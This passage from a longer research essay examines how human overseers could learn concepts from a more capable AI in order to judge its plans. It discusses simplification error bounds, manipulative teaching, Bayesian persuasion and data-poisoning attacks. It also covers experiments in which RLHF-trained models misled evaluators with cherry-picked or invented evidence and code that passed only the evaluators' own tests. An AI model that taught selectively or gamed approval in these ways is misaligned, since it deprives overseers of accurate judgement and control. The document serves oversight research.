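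To catch it, the examiner needs pairs of cases on which the two rules give different answers, such as a well near a church with no cesspool and a well near a cesspool with no church. These pairs are more informative than random cases, but someone has to think of the wrong rule first and then find or build examples with known outcomes. Asking overseers to write down their reasons is an easier way to discover which wrong rules to test. People can misdescribe how they reached a decision, but if an overseer wrote "it's too close to the church", the examiner would know which wells to try next.

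## When does a simplified explanation distort the verdict?

Overseers can pick up a wrong rule on their own, such as avoiding wells near churches. But teachers also knowingly teach rules that aren't quite true, because the truth would take too long to learn. An AI with a month to prepare a panel of overseers would have to simplify almost everything it explained. For oversight, a simplification matters only if the panel would have reached a different verdict after learning the full version.

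### Lies-to-children

The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart discussed "lies-to-children" in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994) and again in *The Science of Discworld*, written with Terry Pratchett. The later book defines a lie-to-children as a false statement that leads a child towards a more accurate explanation, which the child can appreciate only after hearing the false one. *Telling Lies to Children*, a page from SERC, a science education centre at Carleton College, compares these statements to the intermediate steps by which children learn a subject. For example, children studying the carbon cycle may think of energy as a "vital force" before they can use the word "energy" as scientists do.

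The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in his *Tractatus* (1921), comparing his own propositions to a ladder that readers should throw away after climbing it. The comparison with simplified explanations is loose, because he considered his propositions nonsensical, not just false. But in both cases the teacher expects the learner to go on to something better, and an overseer may have to give a verdict before doing so. Willison (2024) quotes Pratchett's remark that most people need just "enough" science, and that they get it through metaphors that cause trouble if they mistake them for the truth.

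Correcting a simplification later can also be harder than it sounds. Using examples from economics, Knuuttila and Morgan argue in *Deidealization* that making a simplified model realistic again involves more than putting back what the modeller took out.

### Useful falsehoods in science

Scientists keep some simplifications permanently. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls these "felicitous falsehoods", inaccurate representations that do their job despite the inaccuracy. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that astronomers may treat planets as points with no size. Biologists use a model of an infinitely large population, in which chance can't change how common a gene is. No real population is infinite, but the model helps biologists understand the effects of evolution by showing what would happen without it.

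Elgin adds in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that many real patterns show up only under assumptions like these. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, gives the example of explaining cooperation with game theory, which assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success. This explanation covers both bacteria and governments. Adding the genetics of bacteria would make it more accurate about bacteria, but it would no longer apply to governments.

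Other philosophers accept that such models are useful but attribute more of their usefulness to what they get right. Michael Strevens argues that a good simplification distorts only details that make no difference to what you want to explain. Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, argue that people shouldn't read models literally. An underground railway map, for instance, may space its stations evenly, but passengers who know how to read it don't form false beliefs about distances. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Collin Rice objects to accounts like Strevens's because many of the best models don't divide neatly into accurate parts that matter and distorted parts that don't.

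Both sides agree that a model has to be accurate enough in some respect, and this depends on how people use it. The ideal gas law, for example, treats a gas as points that don't affect each other. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 24-litre tank, its predicted pressure is within 0.5% of the value from the more realistic van der Waals equation. If you squeeze the same gas into half a litre, the ideal gas law predicts 50 bar and the van der Waals equation predicts 40. Someone who had used the law only on large tanks would have no warning of this discrepancy.

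### How helpful comparisons became false beliefs

Some of the best evidence that simplifications can do harm comes from medical students. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, describe a common mistake about heart failure. A heart pumps harder as more blood fills it, up to a plateau. A fibre of skeletal muscle, which moves the limbs, also pulls harder as you stretch it, but weakens beyond a certain length. Many students assumed that the heart weakens in the same way, and concluded that hearts fail because they stretch too far.

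According to Spiro and colleagues, the muscle in a living heart can't stretch that far. The heart fails because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and it gets bigger as a result. The students had already taken courses on the subject, and some doctors and textbooks made the same mistake.

Teaching contributed to the error. Teachers often introduce heart muscle through skeletal muscle, which is simpler and more familiar. But skeletal muscle always works at full activation, so students who learned about it first had little reason to think about activation in the heart. They then compared the two curves largely by themselves. A teacher who had warned them only about the lesson's simplifications wouldn't have prevented the error.

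Another mistake came from comparing blood vessels to household pipes. The comparison correctly shows that narrow vessels resist flow. But the heart pumps in pulses and blood vessels stretch, which creates other kinds of opposition to the flow. The students knew that vessels stretch, but they thought this mattered only because it changed a vessel's width, since width is what matters in a pipe. Asking them whether blood vessels can stretch would not have revealed the mistake.

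Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, call the general tendency to oversimplify complex material the "reductive bias". For example, people treat a changing process as fixed, or assume that a part will behave the same way inside a system as it does alone. One student, who treated acid and base as simple opposites, reasoned that a patient losing acid by vomiting would be better off having diarrhoea as well, because that loses base and keeps the balance "in the middle". The student overlooked that losing more fluid would make the patient more dehydrated.

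These beliefs are hard to correct because they support one another. Someone who thinks all muscle works alike will find the balloon explanation more plausible, and someone who accepts the balloon explanation has less reason to ask about activation. The simple version is also satisfying and easier to think with. *Toward a Theory of Complex and Cognitive Systems* (Hoffman and Woods, 2005) treats this "reductive tendency" as a necessary consequence of learning, so better lessons might reduce it but probably won't eliminate it.

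Spiro and colleagues don't say how many students held each belief, and they didn't compare them with students who had started with the full account. Without the simple version, some students might have understood even less. The evidence shows that simplifications can leave lasting errors, but not that teachers should avoid simplifying.

### Warnings and better analogies

Warning learners that an explanation is simplified may not prevent these mistakes. Spiro and colleagues found that students made them even when teachers and textbooks had clearly stressed an analogy's limits. Over time, the students forgot the warning but still remembered the analogy. Spiro and colleagues concluded that even very detailed warnings are probably not enough by themselves, though they didn't test this in a controlled experiment.

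Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more optimistic. They defend comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen, although kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, as long as the teacher recognises where the comparison fails. Experiments also support a stronger kind of warning, the refutation text, which states a common false belief, says that it's wrong and explains why. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schroeder and Kucera found that people learned moderately more from refutation texts than from other materials. But these texts usually correct beliefs that readers already have, whereas an overseer would need to avoid being misled by the lesson itself.

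Spiro and colleagues suggest correcting one analogy with another that is just as memorable. They use the example of a muscle fibre, which contracts when tiny arms inside it pull on neighbouring strands:

| Analogy | What it shows | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms move back and forth | Suggests that all the arms pull at once |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The arms pull towards the middle | Oars slip through water, but the arms grip something |
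| A turnbuckle, which draws two threaded rods together | The fibre shortens although its parts stay the same length | Has no separate arms |
| A woven finger trap | The fibre gets thinner as it stretches, up to a limit | Doesn't show what does the pulling |
| A galley on which someone picks the rowers for each stroke | Only some of the arms pull at any moment | Doesn't explain where the energy comes from |

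The learner keeps several of these pictures in mind and focuses on whichever suits the question. Spiro and colleagues reported that this worked well in informal use but hadn't finished testing it formally.

A teacher could likewise use two analogies with the cholera-era council. Comparing sewage to dye in a stream would show the councillors how contamination travels, but it would also suggest that enough clean water makes the sewage harmless. Comparing the infection to seeds would correct this, because a single seed can grow.

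### How much error a decision can tolerate

A simplification can be wrong in some details and still be good enough for an overseer if it leads to nearly the same decisions as the truth. Let V(p) be the true value of a plan p, and let S(p) be the value an overseer would give it using the simplified concept. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every plan under consideration.

If the overseer chooses the plan a with the highest simplified value, and the best plan is really b, then:

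V(a) ≥ S(a) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The first step holds because the simplification overstates a's value by at most ε, the second because a has the highest simplified value, and the third because the simplification understates b's value by at most ε. So the overseer loses at most 2ε by choosing a. They lose the full 2ε only if the simplification overstates a's value by ε and understates b's by ε.

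Often the overseer has to approve or reject a single plan, which should pass if its value is at least some threshold t. If the simplified value differs from the true value by at most ε, the verdict can be wrong only when the true value is within ε of t, because otherwise both values are on the same side of t.

The overseer doesn't know the plan's true value, but they can apply a similar rule to its simplified value, S(p). If S(p) is at least t + ε, they can safely approve the plan. If it is below t − ε, they can safely reject it. Between those values, they need a more detailed explanation.

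Suppose the council learns that a well is safer the further it is from the nearest cesspool. This leaves out the type of ground, which also affects how far sewage travels. The value of each plan is the number of cholera cases it would prevent per year. The council wants a well that prevents at least 50, and the simplification is never wrong by more than 10:

| Well | Simplified value | True value |
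|---|---|---|
| North | 82 | 73 |
| South | 78 | 87 |
| East | 45 | 52 |

If the council can build only one well, it will choose the north well and prevent 14 fewer cases than it could have, which is within the limit of 20. If it judges each well separately, it will correctly approve the north and south wells but wrongly reject the east one. But the east well's simplified value is between 40 and 60, so the councillors could know to ask about the ground before deciding.

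An error that doesn't change which plan people choose can still change whether they approve it. If a simplified explanation overstated the number of cases each well would prevent by 30, the council would still rank the wells correctly and choose the best one. But it could also approve a well that would prevent only 20 cases, because that well would appear to prevent 50.

### When the guarantee fails

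The guarantee holds only if ε covers every plan under consideration, even the strangest. Suppose the AI also proposes a west well, far from any cesspool but in cracked limestone, through which sewage can flow a long way unfiltered. The well's simplified value is 90, but it would actually cause 110 extra cases a year. The council would choose it over the south well and end up with 197 more cases a year. ε would have to be 200 to cover this well, and a guarantee of losing no more than 400 would be useless.

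A simplified explanation can have a low average error and still badly misjudge the plan an AI proposes. If a simplification is off by 5 on 999 plans and overrates one by 200, its average error is only about 5.2. An AI that searches for plans that score highly under the simplification could find that one without trying to mislead anyone, because a plan overrated by 200 will look better than almost any other. Simplifications may also fit an AI's most valuable plans poorly, because people tend to develop simplifications from ordinary cases and those plans may be unusual.

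Several small errors can also combine into a large one. Suppose a plan's value is the product of five factors, and a lesson overstates each by 10%. The lesson will then overstate the plan's value by about 61%, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. Rice's objection matters here because a teacher who checks each simplification separately could find them all harmless and still mislead the overseer.

Finally, the overseer might not know how large ε is. If only the AI understands the full concept, only the AI can directly compare the simplified values with the full ones, and it may be mistaken or lie about the difference. The overseer can estimate ε by testing the simplification on held-out cases, but finding no large error in 59 random cases would still leave room for large errors in up to 5% of plans, possibly including the west well.

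### What a teacher should disclose

The teacher should say where the simplification fails, in terms the overseer can recognise. If the teacher warns the council that a rule fails in cracked rock, rather than just that it isn't perfect, the council knows to find out what lies under the west well.

It would also help to work through a case where the rule fails, such as a distant well in limestone that made people ill. If Spiro and colleagues are right about warnings, the overseer is more likely to remember this example than a sentence of caution. The example would also show the overseer what a failure looks like, which they need to know to spot another.

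The most useful thing to disclose about a missing detail is whether it could change the verdict on the plan. Suppose the type of ground can change a well's value by at most 10. The council can then ignore the ground for the north well, whose simplified value is 32 above the threshold, but not for the east well, whose value is only 5 below it. An overseer with little time could use this information to decide which details to learn.

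One objection is that these disclosures have to be simplified too. "Cracked rock" leaves out how wide the cracks are, which way they run and how much rain falls. Any warning the teacher adds about those details will also leave something out, so the overseer could never get through all the warnings.

The overseer only needs an upper limit on the size of the error, which can be much simpler than a complete description of it. A councillor who knows nothing about geology can understand that an estimate is off by no more than 10 cases a year. The limit doesn't have to be exact, as long as it isn't too low. If the teacher says 10 and the council assumes 20 to be safe, it will need more detail on wells with simplified values from 30 to 70 instead of 40 to 60. If the values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this raises the share of wells that need a closer look from 20% to 40%.

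The council still has to trust somebody about the limit. It could ask a geologist, or a second AI, to look for a well with a simplified value of 60 or more that would really prevent fewer than 50 cases. Finding one would prove that the teacher's limit of 10 was too low, and the councillors could check that one well without learning the whole subject. If nobody finds one, the limit may be right, or everyone may have overlooked the same thing. Doubling the limit wouldn't protect the council from a danger like the west well if neither the teacher nor the people checking had thought about cracks in the rock.

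## How can teaching be told apart from manipulation?

A teacher could leave cracked limestone out of a lesson on purpose as well as by mistake. Suppose the engineer in the cholera example owns the land around the west well and will make money only if the council approves the well. The engineer correctly explains that sewage carries a living poison, then shows the councillors ten real wells. The five near a cesspool made people ill, the five far from one didn't, and none of the ten was in limestone. The councillors learn to judge a well by its distance from a cesspool, so they approve the west well.

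Everything the engineer told the council was true. The council can't object that the engineer chose the examples, because every teacher has to. An honest engineer who had never worked in limestone might have given the same lesson, so a transcript wouldn't show the council whether its engineer was honest. An AI that teaches a concept and also wrote the plan is in much the same position as the landowner if its training rewarded it for getting plans approved.

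### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle surveys the main accounts in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Most of them treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, the landowner didn't manipulate the councillors, because they thought carefully about all ten wells. A more popular definition of manipulation is hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often hides its purpose. The hidden-influence definition fits the landowner better, since the councillors didn't know why they were looking at those particular wells. But it could also count honest teaching as manipulation, because pupils rarely know why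 a teacher picked an example, and it doesn't cover nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice.

According to trickery accounts, a manipulator tries to put someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Noggle's 1996 version includes getting people to pay too much attention to something that matters less. That fits the landowner well and excludes the honest engineer, who caused the same mistake without trying to.

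Pressure accounts of manipulation cover tactics that make it unpleasant to refuse. The landowner didn't use any of these, but an AI might hint that a clever councillor would have understood by now, or warn that more people die with every week of delay. The warning could be true and a good reason to hurry, so overseers can't treat every uncomfortable remark as manipulation.

Teachers can't avoid selecting examples, but that doesn't justify selecting the ones that favour the plan. Noggle gives a similar reply to the argument that "nudges", subtle ways of steering people's choices, are acceptable because some influence is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door.

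It is harder to say what an AI intends. A program that tests many versions of a lesson and keeps the one that wins the most approvals could end up with a misleading lesson without having anything like an intention to mislead. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account covers this case because it counts influence as manipulative if the influencer disregards whether the method reveals good reasons to the other person. A developer who rewarded a tutor only for approvals would have built in that disregard.

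Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. None of these requires a lie. They give the example of someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of which really happened. Applied to an AI teacher, the four terms work as follows:

- An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increased its reward in training. Outsiders can check this if they know how the developer trained it, but an AI doesn't always act on its incentives.
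- It has intent if it acts on the incentive through something like planning. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this, and an AI whose concepts differ from ours may plan in ways that don't look like planning to influence anyone.
- Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't realise how it is trying to change them. An overseer who lacks the concept can hardly avoid this, because they can't see what the lesson left out.
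- Its influence is harmful if people would have been better off without it. To judge this, somebody has to work out what the overseer would have decided after a better lesson.

Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, even though such a program is useful only if it changes what students believe. They suggest that people can consent to such influence. The councillors consented to having their minds changed about cholera, but not to being led to overlook limestone.

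None of these definitions settles every case, but an overseer doesn't need one that does. Moti Gorin, whose account is also in Noggle's survey, describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. An examiner can test part of this without knowing what the AI intended, by checking whether the overseer's verdicts depend more closely on the plans' quality than they did before the lesson.

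### How to persuade a rational judge

Even a perfectly rational overseer who hears only the truth can reach verdicts that suit the teacher. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly.

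With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share q of the innocent ones. When the result is incriminating, the probability of guilt is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This is at least 0.5 when q is at most 3/7. If the prosecutor sets q to 3/7, the judge convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants.

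No other investigation could get more convictions. The judge's estimates of guilt must average 30% across all defendants, and she convicts only when her estimate is at least 50%, so she can convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of them.

Half of the people she convicts are innocent. She knows this, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she can't do better with the evidence she has. All her acquittals are correct. Overall she is right 70% of the time, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence.

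A concept can work like the prosecutor's investigation, because it sorts plans into those that look good and those that don't. A teacher who wanted plans approved would choose a concept that makes all the good plans look good, along with as many of the bad ones as the overseer would tolerate.

Overseers can protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence. If 80% of plans are safe and an overseer approves only those that are at least 95% likely to be safe, the same reasoning limits approvals to 0.80/0.95, or about 84% of plans, and no more than 5% of those will be harmful. But this protection works only if the overseer knows how the teacher designed the lesson. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation never incriminated innocent people, the prosecutor could choose an investigation that incriminated everybody, and the judge would convict them all. An overseer who has just learned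 a concept could easily make a similar mistake about the lesson.

The model also assumes that the prosecutor can't hide a result. An AI might be able to test a harmful plan ten times and mention only a favourable result. If each test has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring the plan, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

### Lessons and attacks

The mathematics of machine teaching can also find the best way to mislead a learner. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, studied attackers who tamper with the data a program learns from. The attacker's problem is:

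minimise over D: R(θ̂) + E(D), where θ̂ is what the learner concludes from the data D

R measures how far the learner's conclusion is from the one the attacker wants, and E measures the effort of changing the data. Zhu writes the teacher's problem in the same form, except that E measures the effort the examples require and has an adjustable weight. The solution is an efficient lesson if the target is the truth and an efficient attack if the target is a convenient falsehood.

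In one demonstration, a program fitted a straight line to the number of days that Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, froze each year from 1900 to 2000. In the real records, that number fell by about 0.1 days per year. Mei and Zhu worked out how an attacker could hide this warming trend while changing the records as little as possible. If the attacker minimises the total number of days added or removed, the best attack changes only one year's record.

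That attacker falsifies the data, which a truthful teacher can't do. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between an honest teacher, who has to label every example correctly, and a lying teacher, who can give an example any label. If the data contain no random noise, an honest teacher can't lead a careful learner to a concept that contradicts any of the examples.

But a false concept can still fit all the examples. A teacher who wanted the learner to approve a poisonous dose could also use the two true results in the earlier drug example. Noisy data give a teacher who uses only true examples even more freedom to mislead. Winters vary so much that someone could probably hide the warming of Lake Mendota with true records, by picking a few mild early winters and a few harsh late ones.

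### Experiments on misled people

An AI can learn to mislead people without being designed to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve. They compared each of two small language models before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

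The evaluators approved more answers after the training, although the answers were barely more accurate. They also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

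The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and supported them with cherry-picked or invented evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about scientific publishing partly because of statistics the model had made up. In another case, a faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones.

These results may not hold up, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that they think made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims, although they call their own evidence partial. The original study is useful for showing what misleading answers can look like, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces them. There are also theoretical reasons to worry about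 training on approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such training makes a model too ready to agree with people, and a tutor with that tendency might not challenge an overseer's old beliefs.

There is better evidence that AI can persuade people when instructed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites large experiments from 2025 in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts its answers were, and less on its size or on tailoring messages to each person. It also cites evidence that AI can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar advantage over experts. A good lesson is full of facts too, so overseers can't protect themselves from manipulation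 just by watching for empty rhetoric.

The experiments closest to teaching are in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. Some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, some had one that always argued for the wrong answer, and others had one that was right half the time.

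Participants who found out the correct answer after each conversation learned which AI to trust. They relied on the AI that was always right 67% of the time and on the AI that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Arguing for the truth gave an AI an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their answers.

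A good record can also make an AI more dangerous. In one experiment, an AI that had been right in four conversations could often talk people into a false answer in the fifth, even with feedback. In another, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. An AI could therefore teach several sound lessons and then use a misleading one to win approval for the plan that best serves its goals.

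A month of study would give an overseer more chances to notice inconsistencies than five short conversations, but the results still suggest two ways to improve a course. Overseers should get independently checked answers throughout the course, not only in the final exam. It may also help to choose overseers who enjoy thinking hard, since Jones and colleagues found that such people resisted persuasion best. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

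### Safeguards against an interested teacher

One precaution is to teach the concept before anyone knows which plan will depend on it. Suppose there are 20 equally likely ways for a well to be unsafe, and the landowner leaves one out of the lesson. If somebody else then proposes an unsafe well, there is a 5% chance that the lesson left out its fault. But a landowner who also writes the plan can leave limestone out of the lesson and propose the west well months later. Early teaching therefore helps only if the teacher can't choose or predict the plan. It also takes a lot of time, because overseers will learn many concepts they never need.

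The council could also look for a teacher with no stake in the decision about the plan. A developer could train a separate AI tutor and reward it for how accurately its pupils judge held-out cases. Because the reward wouldn't depend on what the pupils decide about the plan, the tutor would have no incentive to steer them toward a particular decision.

This assumes that a separate AI knows the concept and has no other reason to favour the plan. A tutor with no stake in the plan might know nothing about limestone. A copy of the AI that wrote the plan may share its aims, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human writing. Reducing a teacher's stake without removing it may not help much. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can even reduce how much information passes between them.

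Two rival teachers could each fill in what the other leaves out. An engineer who wanted to build the south well would have good reason to tell the council about a limestone well that made people ill. This resembles debate between AIs, except that the rivals also compete over which concepts the overseer learns. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models through debate makes them less likely to exploit flaws in feedback from other AIs. This is mildly encouraging, but it is evidence about how models learn, not how people do.

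This works only if the rivals understand the subject, want different verdicts and don't collude. If both engineers owned land on limestone, neither would mention the cracks. The overseer also has to recognise which omission matters, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the truth won't always sound more convincing.

Another AI could monitor the lessons for signs of manipulation. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes an early trial in which some models were told to mislead and others weren't. An AI judge that wasn't told which were which consistently rated the misleading models as more manipulative, citing tactics such as leaving out key facts. But if only the teacher understands a concept, the judge may be unable to identify which facts are missing.

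Examining the teacher's internal activity might not reveal the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a method that was almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own models, it did little better than guessing, though the bugs make this result uncertain too. Kim and colleagues suggest a simpler aid. The model would write a summary after each conversation, which outsiders could check and compare with what other experts would have taught.

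The council can reduce the landowner's control by letting other people add examples. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) describes a formal version of this idea from machine teaching, in which Goldman and Mathias required that a learner still reach the right concept after someone adds to the teacher's examples. They wanted to stop a teacher and learner from using the examples as a secret code, but the requirement also suggests a test for misleading lessons. Adding one contaminated limestone well would disprove the landowner's rule about distance, but not a lesson that had covered the type of rock.

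As with the exam, the true outcomes can't come from the teacher. A random sample of wells may also have to be large to include a rare danger. An expert who already suspected the rock could find a limestone well much faster.

Finally, an examiner can check whether the lesson helps overseers to reject bad plans as well as to accept good ones. Suppose they start out approving half of each:

| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
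|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 50% | 50% |
| After a lesson that teaches | 90% | 10% |
| After a lesson that only persuades | 90% | 85% |

An examiner who tested only good plans would think both lessons had worked equally well. A few correct rejections don't prove that a lesson is fair, either. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example correctly acquits 57% of innocent defendants, even though the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions. That is another reason to test overseers separately on bad plans, especially plans like those the AI tends to propose.

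It would also help to make the AI teach the strongest case against its own plan and say what evidence should lead the overseer to reject it. But a landowner held to this rule could still say "a nearby cesspool" and not mention the rock. The examiner can catch this only by including a limestone well in the test, so somebody other than the landowner has to know that limestone is dangerous. If only the AI knows about a danger, it could teach overseers to reject every bad plan the examiner can think of and still get a dangerous one approved.

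## What can an overseer judge without matching the expert?

An overseer who finishes an AI's course will still know far less than the AI. But people can often usefully judge the work of human experts who know far more than they do. The manager of a physics project may be unable to build its detectors, and members of a grant committee rarely do the research they fund.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the work and make technical judgements about it as practitioners do, without being able to do it. People acquire it by spending a long time talking with practitioners. Collins and Evans conjecture that someone who has only talked about a field could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner on any test that uses only language,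 though they accept that this may be wrong.

### Passing as a physicist

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) used the imitation game to test whether people steeped in a group's language can pass as full members. In the game, a member of the group questions another member and a pretender, then tries to tell which is which. Some of the first players were colour-blind. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, so they should pass as people with normal colour vision. People with normal vision hear much less about being colour-blind, so judges should catch them when they pretend. The paper reported that judges couldn't distinguish people steeped in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out pretenders who lacked that exposure.

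Harry Collins, a sociologist, tested himself on the physics of gravitational waves, which he had studied as an outsider for decades. He couldn't do the calculations or help build the apparatus. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), he and a physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists in the field compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

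In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, he tried again with eight new questions. This time other people answered too, and several groups marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The average scores out of 32 were:

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
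| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |

An overseer's job is more like marking these answers than writing them. Collins could tell the specialists from everyone else, but the social scientists new to the subject gave all four groups similar scores.

But he also marked the physicists down on a question they had got right. He believed the main reason to build a detector underground was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground matter more. An overseer with an outdated understanding could reject a sound plan just as confidently.

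*Spot the physicist*, a review in Physics World, objects that the original game banned mathematical questions, although an experimenter in the field said mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer would rather have a paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test. The low scores of the astronomers and astrophysicists are evidence against this view, but the 2015 questions needed little calculation, which helped Collins.

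Another experiment casts doubt on the strong version of the conjecture. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group, then asked 221 judges which descriptions were genuine. The results imply that an unbiased blind judge would be right about 68% of the time when sighted people pretended to be blind. But an unbiased sighted judge would also be right about 63% of the time when blind people pretended to be sighted, even though blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives. Specialists who had taught blind people to get around for an average of 13 years weren't significantly better than other sighted judges at spotting people pretending to be blind.

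An overseer doesn't need to pass as an expert, and language can teach a lot even to someone who couldn't. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports on a study of 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. The study found that the blind participants had gained a rich understanding of colour from language alone.

### A language with no speakers

Collins passed the first test after nearly a decade of immersion, far longer than the month an overseer might have. He went to almost every conference in the field and spent more time with its physicists than with other sociologists.

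Collins was also learning whom to believe. In 1996, the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming new evidence for gravitational waves he thought he had detected years before. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. To an outsider, the paper looked like a major discovery, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of a leading preprint server. Collins found this kind of knowledge the hardest to keep up to date. When the first detection of gravitational waves prompted a rush of emails in 2015, he knew, at least roughly, only 20 of the 45 people whose emails he had saved. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

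Collins and Evans call interactional expertise "parasitical", because the language of a field withers or becomes distorted without people who use it in their work. If only a machine has a concept, there are no such people. The overseer could talk to the AI, or watch many copies of it use the concept to solve problems, which would be a little like joining a community. But the copies might all make the same mistake, so their conversations wouldn't expose it. They could also use familiar words in unfamiliar ways, as Gemma did with "lack".

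### Choosing between two experts

An overseer who can't join a community of experts has to judge them from outside. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a novice's trust in an expert has to be blind, because the novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can still have good grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. All five are weaker when the expert is a superhuman AI and the other experts are copies of it or similar models.

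Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't check it and exoteric if they can. Many of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the novice has to rely partly on how the experts argue. Speed and polish are poor evidence of knowledge, because people can be coached in them and language models are nearly always quick and fluent. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves several rebuttals unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Teaching makes some esoteric statements exoteric. For example, a councillor who has learned how cholera spreads can check whether a new well is dangerously close to a cesspool.

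The agreement of other experts is worth much less when they are all AIs. Suppose models A and B both approve a plan. The strength of this evidence is:

P(A and B approve | safe) / P(A and B approve | harmful) = [P(A approves | safe) / P(A approves | harmful)] × [P(B approves | A approves, safe) / P(B approves | A approves, harmful)]

If A approves 90% of safe plans and 30% of harmful ones, its approval is three times as likely for a safe plan. An overseer who started out thinking the plan 50% likely to be safe should now think it 75% likely. What B adds depends on how independent it is:

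- If B is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of A's, the overseer's estimate should rise to 90%.
- If B is an exact copy that always agrees with A, the estimate should stay at 75%, and a thousand more copies wouldn't change it.
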